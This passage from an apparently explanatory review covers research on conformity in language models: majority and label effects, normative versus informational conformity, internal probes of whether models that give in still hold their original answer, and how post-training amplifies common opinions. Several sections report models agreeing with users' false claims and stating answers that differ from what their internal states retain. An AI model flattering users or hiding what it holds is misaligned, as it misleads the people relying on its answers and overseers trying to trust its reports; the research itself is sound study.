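Bellina and colleagues found that conformity fell markedly when just 20 per cent of replies were correct, and almost disappeared at an even split. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because this result came from a model with 32 billion parameters that had at least two allies, rather than one, among ten replies. The larger models in the table also conformed less with each added ally. It is unclear why a single ally would make a smaller model conform more. One dissenter could make a suspiciously uniform group more believable, but nobody has tested this.

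Group labels changed the ally's effect. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, a correct ally from the same group left conformity at about 16 per cent, but a correct ally from the other group raised it from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent. When the majority came from the other group, an ally from the model's own group lowered conformity from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent. The highest rate, 35.8 per cent, occurred when a model with the safety credential faced a credentialed majority and a correct ally without one.

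The researchers interpret this as a correct answer backfiring because of who gives it. But an outsider's label also stands out, whereas nothing draws attention to the labels when all seven peers share one. The study did not test an outsider who agrees with the wrong majority, which would show whether this contrast alone raises conformity. When the models used reasoning, the backfire disappeared on average, and a correct human facing a majority of AI assistants lowered conformity from 8.1 to 6.9 per cent.

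### Copying what pays

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes an experiment in which models, unlike those in the experiments above, could see which peers had done well. It used a search game from an earlier study of people. Sixteen players search a grid of 101 by 101 cells for 15 rounds. Each cell has a hidden payoff of up to 100, and nearby cells tend to have similar payoffs. Before each move, each player sees where it and its three neighbours have searched and what each search earned.

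The language-model agents all ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The researchers compared them with the people in the earlier study and with two Bayesian search programs, which estimate the whole payoff surface from the results so far and use that estimate to choose the next cell. A move counted as copying if it landed within three cells of a neighbour's previous position. The last column shows the correlation between players' copying rates and their payoffs, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none.

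| Players | Moves counted as copying | Correlation with payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, default prompt | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language model, told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 |
| People | 54% | 0.69 |
| Bayesian search programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |

Copying is associated with 6 per cent of the variation in payoff for the default agents and 48 per cent for people, based on the squared correlations. The researchers conclude that the language model mostly copied positions regardless of their payoffs.

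The measure of copying is too loose to establish that. The Bayesian programs have no rule for copying anyone, yet three quarters of their moves count as copying because they go where payoffs are high, and their neighbours are often there too. All but three of the default agents' 7,680 opening moves were to the exact centre of the grid, so an agent that stayed there in the second round was recorded as copying its neighbours. Starting the agents at random positions removes this problem, and the correlation was still well below the human figure, though the people had searched different landscapes.

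A direct test of payoff bias would measure whether an agent moves towards the neighbour with the highest payoff when the three neighbours are in different places. It would also have to record how many neighbours are at each place. If two of the three are on the same high-payoff peak, an agent that joins them could be following either the payoff or the majority.

### Where majority size is still mixed in

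The contest between one expert and one language model isolates the effect of expertise, because neither side has a majority. The coloured groups isolate the effect of similarity, because group size is fixed. These studies do not test prestige in the strict sense, since "scientist" and "judge" are titles and no prompt included how often others had copied a source. The search game does not separate the effect of payoff from that of the number of neighbours.

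The labelled majorities were also unanimous or had a single dissenter, so they show that a label adds weight to a group but not how it changes the adoption curve. De Marzo's formula gives a rough prediction if the answers the model gives alone again stand in for its response to an even split. β is then half the natural logarithm of the factors that Bajaj and Tiganj measured for nine sources.

| Nine sources described as | Implied β | Chance of adopting the view of six of the nine |
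|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.0 | 93% |
| Other language models | 1.9 | 77% |
| Friends | 1.2 | 68% |

Six out of nine is 67 per cent, so the same model would copy almost proportionally among friends and conform strongly among experts. Testing this would require a separate adoption curve for each label. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* plots such curves for simulated learners, one for demonstrators who seem similar to the learner and one for those who seem different, each against the diagonal of proportional copying.

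## Whether the model changes its mind or only its answer

When a person or model changes its answer after seeing the majority's, the change alone does not show the reason. Deutsch and Gerard complained in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) that most earlier researchers had not distinguished between kinds of group influence, and psychologists still use the two categories they named. In informational conformity, a person treats the group's answer as evidence of what is true. In normative conformity, a person goes along with the group to gain approval or avoid rejection. Informational conformity normally changes the person's own opinion, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, but normative conformity can leave that private opinion unchanged.

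Even with people, it is hard to tell whether they have changed their minds or only their answers. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* gives the example of a medical assistant who follows a senior physician's advice, perhaps because the physician knows more, has power, or both.

### What fitting in could mean for a model

A language model could behave as if it had friends or a job to lose. Its training text describes many people who agree with their colleagues in public and disagree in private, and a model trained on it could reproduce the pattern. Later training on human ratings could also reward agreement. Neither explanation requires a wish for approval, so a workable definition has to be about behaviour. A model conforms normatively if its answer depends on who will see it, or on what will happen to the model afterwards, while the information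 its peers have stays the same.

An experimenter can test for informational conformity by changing how much the peers know while keeping the audience fixed, and for normative conformity by changing whether anyone will see the answer while keeping the peers' knowledge fixed. Researchers who study people use private answers for the second test because, as *Majority rules* notes, these are less likely to produce normative conformity. When the experimenter asks a model again in private, the peers' answers have to stay in the context. Deleting them would remove the evidence along with the audience, and the model would probably return to its old answer whichever kind of conformity had changed it.

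Several results already described fit the informational reading. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that models shifted most towards words they already used, and in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* a wrong answer kept most of its effect even when there was nobody to please. Hussain and Nielbo found that peers were more persuasive when they gave a reason, but not when they merely sounded confident. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) attributes much of a model's switching to how uncertain it was before anyone disagreed.

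Other results look more like fitting in. The arbitrary colour labels in *LLMs Trust Their Own* changed conformity although they carried no information. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) told seven small models that a user believed a wrong answer, and the models agreed 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Agreement differed by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model between users who claimed to be beginners and users who claimed to be experts, but "I believe" consistently produced more agreement than "They believe". A learner weighing evidence should respond more to expertise than to whether the opinion belongs to the person it is talking to. However, this experiment involved a single user, not a majority.

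### A named vote and a secret one

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) directly varied whether others would see a model's vote. The prompt placed the model in a meeting with 19 other people to decide by majority vote whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It gave the model a "private preference" for one fruit and said that several colleagues, four in the main comparison, preferred the other. One sentence stated either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see the model's name and vote.

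The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.1, a Gemini 2.5 model, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They collected 120 votes in each condition and swapped the fruits to cancel out any preference for one of them.

| Comparison | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| Named ballot instead of a secret one | 4 of 6 |
| Named ballot that counts in a performance review, instead of one that does not | 5 of 6 |
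| Named ballot among permanent colleagues, instead of temporary ones | 4 of 6 |
| Colleagues who have seen the room, instead of ones who have not | 5 of 6 |

GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but conformed much more when the vote counted in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of the changes, including the one about what the colleagues knew. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time under the named ballot.

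By the behavioural definition, most of these models show normative conformity. It is less clear whether the result applies outside the experiment, because the model's preference came from a line in the prompt, so it had no view of its own to give up or conceal. Calling that preference "private" and then announcing a public vote also suggests a familiar story in which an employee keeps quiet and goes along. A performance review has no obvious connection with fruit, so a model could take its mention as a hint about which answer the prompt's writer wanted. A fairer test would use questions on which the model has a stable preference of its own.

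The counts also call for some caution because GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the Gemini model ran at a temperature of 0. Their 120 votes therefore contain much less information than 120 independent votes, and a small change in probability could switch nearly all of them.

Bito and colleagues also recorded the numbers that Llama 3.1 70B computes just before it votes, and compared how they changed when the ballot became named and when the colleagues became better informed. In roughly the first 25 of the model's layers, or stages of processing, the two changes pointed in different directions. They became similar only near the end, where the model produces its vote. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of conformity have different mechanisms. But one change in wording was about ballots and the other about wall colour and lighting, and any two sentences on different subjects could produce such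 a difference. Testing a third pair of sentences, on something irrelevant to the vote, would show how much difference to expect from subject matter alone.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), groups of 20 agents discussed a proposed rule, such as a return to the office five days a week. The prompts assigned 16 agents a private belief against the rule and four a belief in favour. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, between 64 and 94 per cent of the opponents' public statements were neutral or supportive. The opponents' prompts included an instruction to fit in and a statement that others seemed to support the rule. Without either, the range was still 52 to 92 per cent.

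YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction and not from the instructions, but the prompts assigned the belief and called it private, and a neutral statement counted as conformity. Conformity averaged 88 per cent when a few people had casually mentioned the rule and was no higher when a chief executive or a government had imposed it, which is odd if the model fits in to avoid trouble.

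### How many changes need a group at all

A model may also change its answer just because someone asks again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with groups of five GPT-4o agents, which first answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions separately. On 1,040 of the questions where the agents disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning. All three conditions started from the same first answer, so the researchers could sort the 5,200 agent-question pairs by which conditions changed the answer.

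| What happened | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changed without any peers | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| It held alone, but the agent adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| It also held against the bare answers, but the agent adopted a peer's answer after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% |
| The answer never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

More than half of the cases with any change therefore needed no peers. The researchers reserve the term "strict conformity" for the 960 cases in which the peers' bare answers were enough to change the agent's answer, which is 29.3 per cent of the cases in which the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. Counting every change made after the agent saw the peers' answers would have given 46.9 per cent.

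Even 29.3 per cent may be too high. All five agents ran on the same model, so an agent might well have given a peer's answer on another try. An answer that stayed the same in the one retry without peers could still change by chance when the agent saw its peers' answers, and happen to match one of them. A second retry without peers would show how often this happens. Results also differed widely between models. On the questions where each model's own agents disagreed, reconsidering alone changed 11.9 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74.1 per cent of Qwen3-Plus's. The wording of the prompt matters too. In a separate test, "reconsider" changed about twice as many of GPT-4o's answers as "answer again".

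These categories do not map onto informational and normative conformity, because a bare answer is also evidence. One comparison favours the informational reading. Among agents that had kept their answers when alone, those that started with a wrong answer and had at least one correct peer switched to the right answer 33.1 per cent of the time. Those that started with the right answer switched to a peer's wrong answer 24.4 per cent of the time. Both figures are adjusted for the number of peers that supported the agent's first answer. An agent that combines its peers' answers with its own knowledge would be expected to favour correct peers, whereas an agent that switches only to fit in would have no reason to favour them.

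### Reading a premise that nobody stated

If a model gives in only outwardly, its original view might still be detectable inside it. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for that view using questions that require an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Família, a model has to get from the basilica to Spain, then to Madrid. Spain is the "bridge", and neither the question nor any answer mentions it. The model first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome.

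A language model represents each position in a text as a long list of numbers, which every layer revises. Ni and Zou used a method called the Jacobian lens to translate this list into words at the point where the second answer begins. An older method, the logit lens, treats an intermediate list as if it were the final one. The Jacobian lens first corrects for the average effect the remaining layers have on the output. Both methods produce a ranking of every token in the model's vocabulary.

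The score is the share of readings in which the original bridge ranked among the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated bridge. The models' vocabularies contain 128,000 to 262,000 tokens. Ni and Zou chose which layers to read before running each model's main test. The scores below cover only the cases in which the model gave in. In the last two columns, "(answer submitted)" replaced the model's first answer in the context.

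| Model | Gave in | Score for the original bridge | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The original bridge was still detectable in three of the four models after they had conformed, and in all four when their first answer was hidden. With that answer hidden, the models must have derived the bridge again from the question. Hiding the answer also greatly changed the conformity rates. Qwen3.5-4B rarely conformed when its first answer was visible and nearly always did when it was hidden.

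Most of these signals are faint. With a cut-off at the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the score was 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the others. When the first answer was visible, the logit lens scored no higher than 0.06 in any model. The test also covers only facts that a model could already answer step by step, which made up 3 to 9 per cent of the collection.

A low score does not show that the model has changed its mind. In a control, a coordinator ordered the agents to give a set reply whatever they believed. Nobody tried to persuade them, yet the original bridge scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and close to zero in the other three models. A model that is told what to say may not work out its own answer.

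Ni and Zou also tried to restore the original answer by adding the direction associated with the original bridge to the models' internal activations. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely one 41 per cent of the time in Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 per cent for an unrelated bridge. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

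### From a readable premise to a concealed belief

These findings suggest that a model which gave in was complying without believing the majority's answer. Ni and Zou do not claim to have detected beliefs, although they write that the Qwen agents look like people who comply in public only. The full argument needs four premises:

1. The original bridge is still present inside the model when it states the majority's answer.
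2. The model treats that bridge as true.
3. A model that treats the bridge as true also treats its original answer as true.
4. A model that treats one answer as true and states another is complying.

The evidence is strongest for the presence of the bridge, but studies that look for the answer itself find something different. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) trained a simple classifier, or probe, to read the correct option from Llama 3.1 8B's internal state when the model answered alone. After three other models had argued for the same wrong option, the probe found the correct one only 18.8 per cent of the time, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The wrong answer had replaced the right one inside the model as well as in its reply. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a user's wrong opinion kept the same model from ever forming a strong preference for the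 correct answer. The model may therefore keep the bridge but lose the answer. However, Ni and Zou also tried to read answer letters, and when agents were ordered to report a particular letter, their method never found the agent's own letter in 1,000 cases, so failing to find an answer is weak evidence that the model has lost it.

A model can contain the bridge without treating it as true. A question about the Sagrada Família will tend to bring up Spain whatever the model goes on to say. The bridge behind the peers' answer was also detectable, with a score of 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, so if detecting a bridge showed belief, the model would believe both.

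*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides more direct evidence, although it concerns a single user instead of a majority. In twelve open models, many of the same attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) were active when a model judged a false statement and when it faced a user's false claim. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy in judging facts barely changed. Before they were switched off, a signal that the claim was wrong seems to have made the model agree less often.

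Such a signal does not always affect the answer. On some logic problems in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. The researchers could read the rejection inside a Llama model, but strengthening or weakening that signal left the model's answers effectively unchanged. The same intervention did change a Gemma model's answers. Researchers therefore have to test in each model whether the information they can read affects its decisions.

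The step from bridge to answer can also fail. A model could keep Spain as the bridge but change its mind about Spain's capital. The models almost never gave in on capitals, where such a change seems implausible. They gave in on questions such as which country a person's birthplace is in, where the second step may be less secure. Gemma gave in 24 per cent of the time when the peers stated the correct bridge and got only the second step wrong, about as often as when they just gave a wrong answer. Results from the Qwen models partly answer this objection, since strengthening the bridge sometimes brought back the original answer.

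The last premise does not account for ordinary changes of mind. Suppose a model gives its original answer a probability of 95 per cent, and the majority multiplies the odds against it by 67, as ten participants did for one word in the missing-word experiment. The original answer still has a probability of 22 per cent. The model would state the majority's answer because that answer had become more likely, and traces of the old one would remain without any pretence. This seems to me the most serious gap, because reading out the old answer alone cannot close it.

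The argument does support the weaker conclusion that giving in need not erase what a model can work out for itself. A better test of compliance would combine the two designs by reading the bridge under both a named and a secret ballot. If the audience changed the stated answer but not the internal reading, fitting in would be a more convincing explanation. Training to please people is probably not the main cause. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared models from four families before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and the earlier versions gave in at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. The models could still have learned from human text to go along with others. Results about facts also may not apply to opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that agreement on facts and agreement on opinions had similar internal representations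 in one model and more distinct ones in another.

### What the next reader copies

The two kinds of conformity lead people to behave differently once the group has gone, but this often isn't true of language models. Reading a context does not change what a model learned in training, so it starts a new conversation from its original view, whether or not the majority had persuaded it. The text it wrote remains, however. Another model that reads this text gets the stated answer without the reason for it, and counts the first model as one more demonstrator.

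In the discussions YS simulated, the agents' stated views can differ widely from their assigned ones. Only 20 per cent of the agents supported the rule in private. If 64 per cent of the others also appear to support it, a reader sees 71 per cent support, and if 94 per cent do, the reader sees 95 per cent. A proportional copier would then adopt the rule with a probability of 71 to 95 per cent instead of 20. A model with a majority force of 2 would adopt it about 85 per cent of the time even at the lower figure. These figures are upper limits, because some of the conforming statements were only neutral. The agents were misled in the same direction. When YS asked agents from three models in private how many of the group opposed the rule, their estimates were 14 to 38 percentage points below the true 80 per cent.

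Concealed disagreement could still matter if agents voiced it once someone else spoke up. One agent's open objection raised public opposition by more than 30 percentage points in 48 per cent of scenarios for GPT-4o, but in at most 26 per cent for the other seven models. YS then had the objector report an anonymous poll in which 80 per cent opposed the rule. Public opposition rose by that much in 36 per cent of scenarios for Llama 3.3 70B, up from 9 per cent, but in only 25 per cent for GPT-4o and in none for Kimi-K2.7. If the agents had kept quiet only because they thought they were alone, the poll should have had a much larger effect.

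## Whether training makes the more common opinion win

A majority opinion in the training data can affect every answer a model gives, whereas one in the context affects only that conversation. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. In post-training, its developers then adjust it with smaller sets of example answers, comparisons or scores. Pretraining gives little reason to expect more than proportional copying, in which a model expresses each opinion about as often as it appears in the data. Some post-training methods give reason to expect the model to express the more common opinion more often than that.

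### What prediction alone would do

Suppose that 60 per cent of the texts that continue a certain question answer "yes" and the rest answer "no". For each text, pretraining applies a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. A model that gives "yes" a probability of q has an average penalty of

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The expected loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.673 at q = 0.6 and 0.696 at q = 0.7. It is lowest at exactly 0.6, the opinion's actual share, and the same reasoning works for any other share. A perfect predictor sampled at random therefore copies opinions in proportion to how common they are. The relevant share is the one among texts like the one the model is continuing, so the same model can favor one opinion after the opening of a newspaper editorial and the other after a forum post.

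In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political content of real training data with the stances of models trained on it. They sampled documents from six datasets and used other language models to label them. Only 2 to 6 per cent of the documents took a political side, and every dataset had between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the researchers subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided by the total. They measured the models' stances on a similar scale, using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, across 72 wordings.

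OLMo 3's developers publish its training data, and the model's stances correlated with those in the data at 0.91 to 0.96, depending on the stage of training. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon2 11B and 0.66 for Pythia 12B, which gave many invalid answers. The Pythia correlation could be due to chance.

These correlations cannot show whether the copying is proportional, because a correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, whatever its slope. For example, the share of supporting documents on eight issues might run in equal steps from 15 to 85 per cent. A model that squares the odds on each issue is strongly conformist, since it turns a share of 65 per cent into 78, but its stances would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the data. A model that moved only half as far from an even split as the data did would have a correlation of exactly 1. Researchers would need the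 slope to test for proportional copying.

The datasets are also too similar to show which one shaped a model. The stances in the four pretraining datasets correlate at 0.96 on average, so Falcon2's answers would probably match OLMo's data nearly as well as Falcon2's own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association, not as proof that changing the data would change the model.

### When equal shares do not count equally

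What a model learns depends on more than frequency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in another they followed a consistent false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c instead of ab + ac.

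The largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the probability when the errors were random, but only 48.8 per cent when they followed a rule (49.3 per cent when both solutions had the same length). Random errors therefore got less than their share of the probability, while consistent errors got about as much as correct solutions.

These figures count every wrong answer that the error-generating program could have produced. Comparing the correct answer with only one wrong answer makes the preference for truth look much stronger. By that measure, the same model favoured the correct solution in 87.4 per cent of pairs. If a model gives half of its probability to the correct answer and divides the rest equally among twelve possible errors, each error gets about 4 per cent, so the correct answer wins every comparison even though the model has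 no overall preference for it. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the study after correcting for this effect.

The disadvantage of random errors could be a majority effect. Random errors share no method, so the correct method is the most common one in the data even though half of the solutions are wrong. One of Krestnikov's tests counts against this explanation. Spreading the errors over ten false rules made the correct rule ten times as common as any one false rule, yet its share of the probability fell from 47.9 per cent with one false rule to 38.7 per cent with ten. But the test used only models with 3.5 million parameters, and the measure gives values that are too low for models of that size.

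In models with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters, the probability of the correct answer depended on whether the model could predict the error from the problem. The correct answer had about 55 to 57 per cent of the probability when the errors were unpredictable, but only 43 to 45 per cent when a visible digit in the problem determined the error. Lower confidence in the correct answer could also explain part of that fall.

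When errors were consistent, the model usually favoured the more common answer. If the false rule accounted for 60 per cent of the solutions, the model rated the false answer as more probable in 72 per cent of pairs, and at 80 per cent it did so in 90 per cent. These results do not establish conformist transmission, because they measure how often the model rated the false answer higher, not the probability that it would adopt that answer. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would rate the more common answer higher in every pair.

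*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a majority can also teach a model which kinds of text to rely on. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, one in five texts written like newspaper articles and the other in five written like novels. After training, the model gave the newspaper version the higher probability 63.9 per cent of the time. It still favoured that version when the test sentences were worded like a novel.

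Li and colleagues then added neutrally worded texts about some of the people, each supporting one version or the other. The preference for newspapers disappeared when these texts supported the two styles equally often, and it reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. They measured the preference on other people, whose facts appeared once in each style, so a majority on one set of facts changed how the model weighed another set that had no majority. In cultural evolution terms, this is closer to success bias than to conformity, except that the model favored the style other texts agreed with rather than a successful one.

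### Eleven mixtures of two opinions

To find out whether training gives the more common opinion more than its share, researchers have to control how common each opinion is in the training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for post-training in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers were on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

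The training examples were rewordings of half of the questions, 25 for each question, produced with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The first group's answer was right in 0 to 100 per cent of the examples, in steps of 10, and the second group's answer was right in the rest. The researchers tested each model on the original wording of these questions, which it had never seen, and on the other half of the questions, which the training did not cover.

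The experiments used three models that had only been pretrained, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and three methods of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce an example answer. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model is given two answers and learns to make the one marked as better more likely relative to the other. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model generates eight answers, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. All five training sequences began with SFT, and four continued with DPO, GRPO or both in either order. Every stage except the last used an even mixture of the two groups' answers.

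Two scores describe the outcome. If n₁ is the number of questions on which the model chose the first group's answer, n₂ is the number on which it chose the second group's, and p is the first group's share of the examples, then

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

amplification = agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5.

After SFT on examples that were 60 per cent Democratic, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 72 per cent, an amplification of 12 percentage points. The table averages this amplification over the eight mixtures from 10 to 90 per cent, excluding the even one. A model that matches the mixture scores 0, one that always takes the more common side scores 25, and one that always splits evenly scores −25.

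| Training path | Covered questions: average | Covered questions: range | Other questions: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, every training path amplified the more common opinion on average. Among the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups, only Qwen3 on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO showed the opposite effect. The result also held when the researchers changed the random seeds, started from models that were already post-trained, or mixed in up to five times as many general-knowledge questions.

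The effect on other questions was weaker. Agreement still rose with the share of examples, but mostly between 30 and 70 per cent. Outside that range, the models' answers leaned less towards the more common side than the examples did. Only OLMo's answers to the party questions leaned further than the examples there, and only on the first two paths.

Reasoning before answering removed most of the amplification. For these runs, GPT-5.4 wrote an argument of 60 to 120 words for each example answer, and the models learned to write their own before choosing. Agreement on covered questions stayed close to the share of examples, and amplification became negative on the two paths that ended with DPO. The result was nearly proportional across the whole set of questions, but the models were almost certain of each answer. The software always chose the most probable next word, which need not lead to the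 more common answer when a model reasons first.

A test with the options in reverse order raises a more serious doubt about what the models learned, because in most cases agreement with a group fell as its share of the examples rose. The models seem to have kept choosing the same numbers as before, although those numbers now stood for the other side's answers. A learned preference for certain numbers could also explain some of the effect on questions outside the training. For example, the evangelical answer had the higher number on 67 per cent of the religion questions covered in training, so a model that had only learned to prefer high numbers would lean towards evangelicals on new questions too.

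### Whether amplification is conformist transmission

Positive amplification has the same form as conformist transmission, in which a learner adopts the more common view at a rate higher than its share of the examples. But Liu and colleagues recorded only the option that each model rated most probable, which can make a model that reproduces views in proportion to their share of the examples appear to amplify the more common one.

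Suppose 60 per cent of the examples are Democratic, and they are distributed at random across the questions, each of which has 25 rewordings. The Democratic answer is then the more common one on about 85 per cent of the questions. A model that exactly reproduced the mix of answers to each question would give the Democratic answer the higher probability on those questions, so its agreement would be 85 per cent and its amplification 25 points. Averaged over the eight mixtures, such a model would score about 21, more than any of the 45 combinations in the experiment. The score alone is therefore not evidence that a model gives the more common answer a higher probability than its share of the examples.

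The researchers repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification shrank on all five paths, most of all after SFT alone, but remained positive. However, this second score compares the model with each group's actual survey answers, and many groups answered similarly. If 60 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans chose option A, a model that gives A a 60 per cent probability matches the Democrats exactly and gets the maximum agreement score of 1. This would count as amplification even if A was also the answer in 60 per cent of the training examples.

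The models' confidence is more informative. Liu and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certain). A model evenly divided between two answers scores 0 on a question with two options and 0.57 on one with five. With an even mixture of examples, average confidence was below 0.25 after SFT alone, which is compatible with proportional copying. It was about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, nearly 0.8 when DPO followed GRPO, and over 0.9 when GRPO followed DPO. The models trained with DPO strongly favored one answer on most questions, although the examples were balanced overall. DPO therefore seems to exaggerate small differences, while SFT may only reproduce them.

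The analogy with conformist transmission also fails in other ways. Conformist transmission concerns the probability of adopting one view, whereas agreement counts answers to many questions. In this experiment, the more common answer came from the same group on every question, so a model could learn to answer like a Democrat without responding to how common each answer was on any particular question. When the Democratic answer has a 60 per cent share, DPO marks it as better in 60 per cent of comparisons and GRPO rewards it 60 per cent of the time. Neither method gives the model demonstrators to copy, and learning from rewards is closer to payoff bias than to conformist transmission.

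A direct test would use SFT alone, vary the balance of answers in the training examples from question to question, and sample each model's answer to each question many times. Plotting how often a model gives an answer against that answer's share of the examples would produce a true adoption curve.

### How tuning can count the same majority twice

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain one way post-training can exaggerate a majority. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to produce answers with a high reward. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other, the first gets a slightly higher reward. A language model that only maximises reward will then give the first answer every time. Xiao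 and colleagues call this preference collapse.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result has a simple form:

tuned probability ∝ reference probability × e^(reward/λ).

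The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be rescaled to add up to 1. In the standard model of human comparisons, the share of people who prefer an answer is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. When λ is 1, the tuned probability is therefore proportional to the reference probability times the share of people who prefer the answer.

Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of 0.6 and 60 per cent of people prefer it. Multiplying each answer's probability by the share of people who prefer it gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for this answer and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for its rival, so the tuned probability is 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. The same 60 per cent majority may count twice here, through the text that people wrote and through the comparisons they made. If the reference model starts at 0.5, the products are 0.30 and 0.20, and the tuned probability is 0.6. It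 matches the share of people who prefer the answer because the reference model gave both answers the same probability.

Xiao and colleagues show that this happens even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly, so better data would not fix it. A weaker penalty makes the effect larger. For other values of λ, the tuned odds are the reference odds times the human preference odds raised to the power 1/λ, as in the power form of the adoption curve. The table shows the tuned probability of an answer that 60 per cent of people prefer.

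| Reference probability | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 60% | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 77% | 98.9% |

DPO needs no separate reward model, but its loss is smallest at the same point. Liu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1, which helps explain why their DPO models were so confident even with balanced examples. Twenty-five rewordings cannot split evenly, and the closest split, 13 to 12, gives odds of 1.08 to 1. A coefficient of 0.1 raises these odds to the tenth power, making them 2.2 to 1, or a probability of 69 per cent.

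The formula describes the end point of training, which a real run may never reach. In the GRPO runs, λ was zero, so a model that fully maximised its reward would have taken the more common side every time. Yet the paths that ended with GRPO amplified least. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO learns from differences between the model's own eight answers, so it has nothing to learn from when all eight choose the same option.

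Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which favours spreading probability over several answers. With the right weight on this penalty, a model that optimised the training objective perfectly would match people's preferences exactly. In tests, a version of this method reduced the divergence between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences by 29 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 41 per cent for OPT 1.3B. The method would still reproduce whatever balance of opinion existed among the people making the comparisons.

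### Undoing a learned preference

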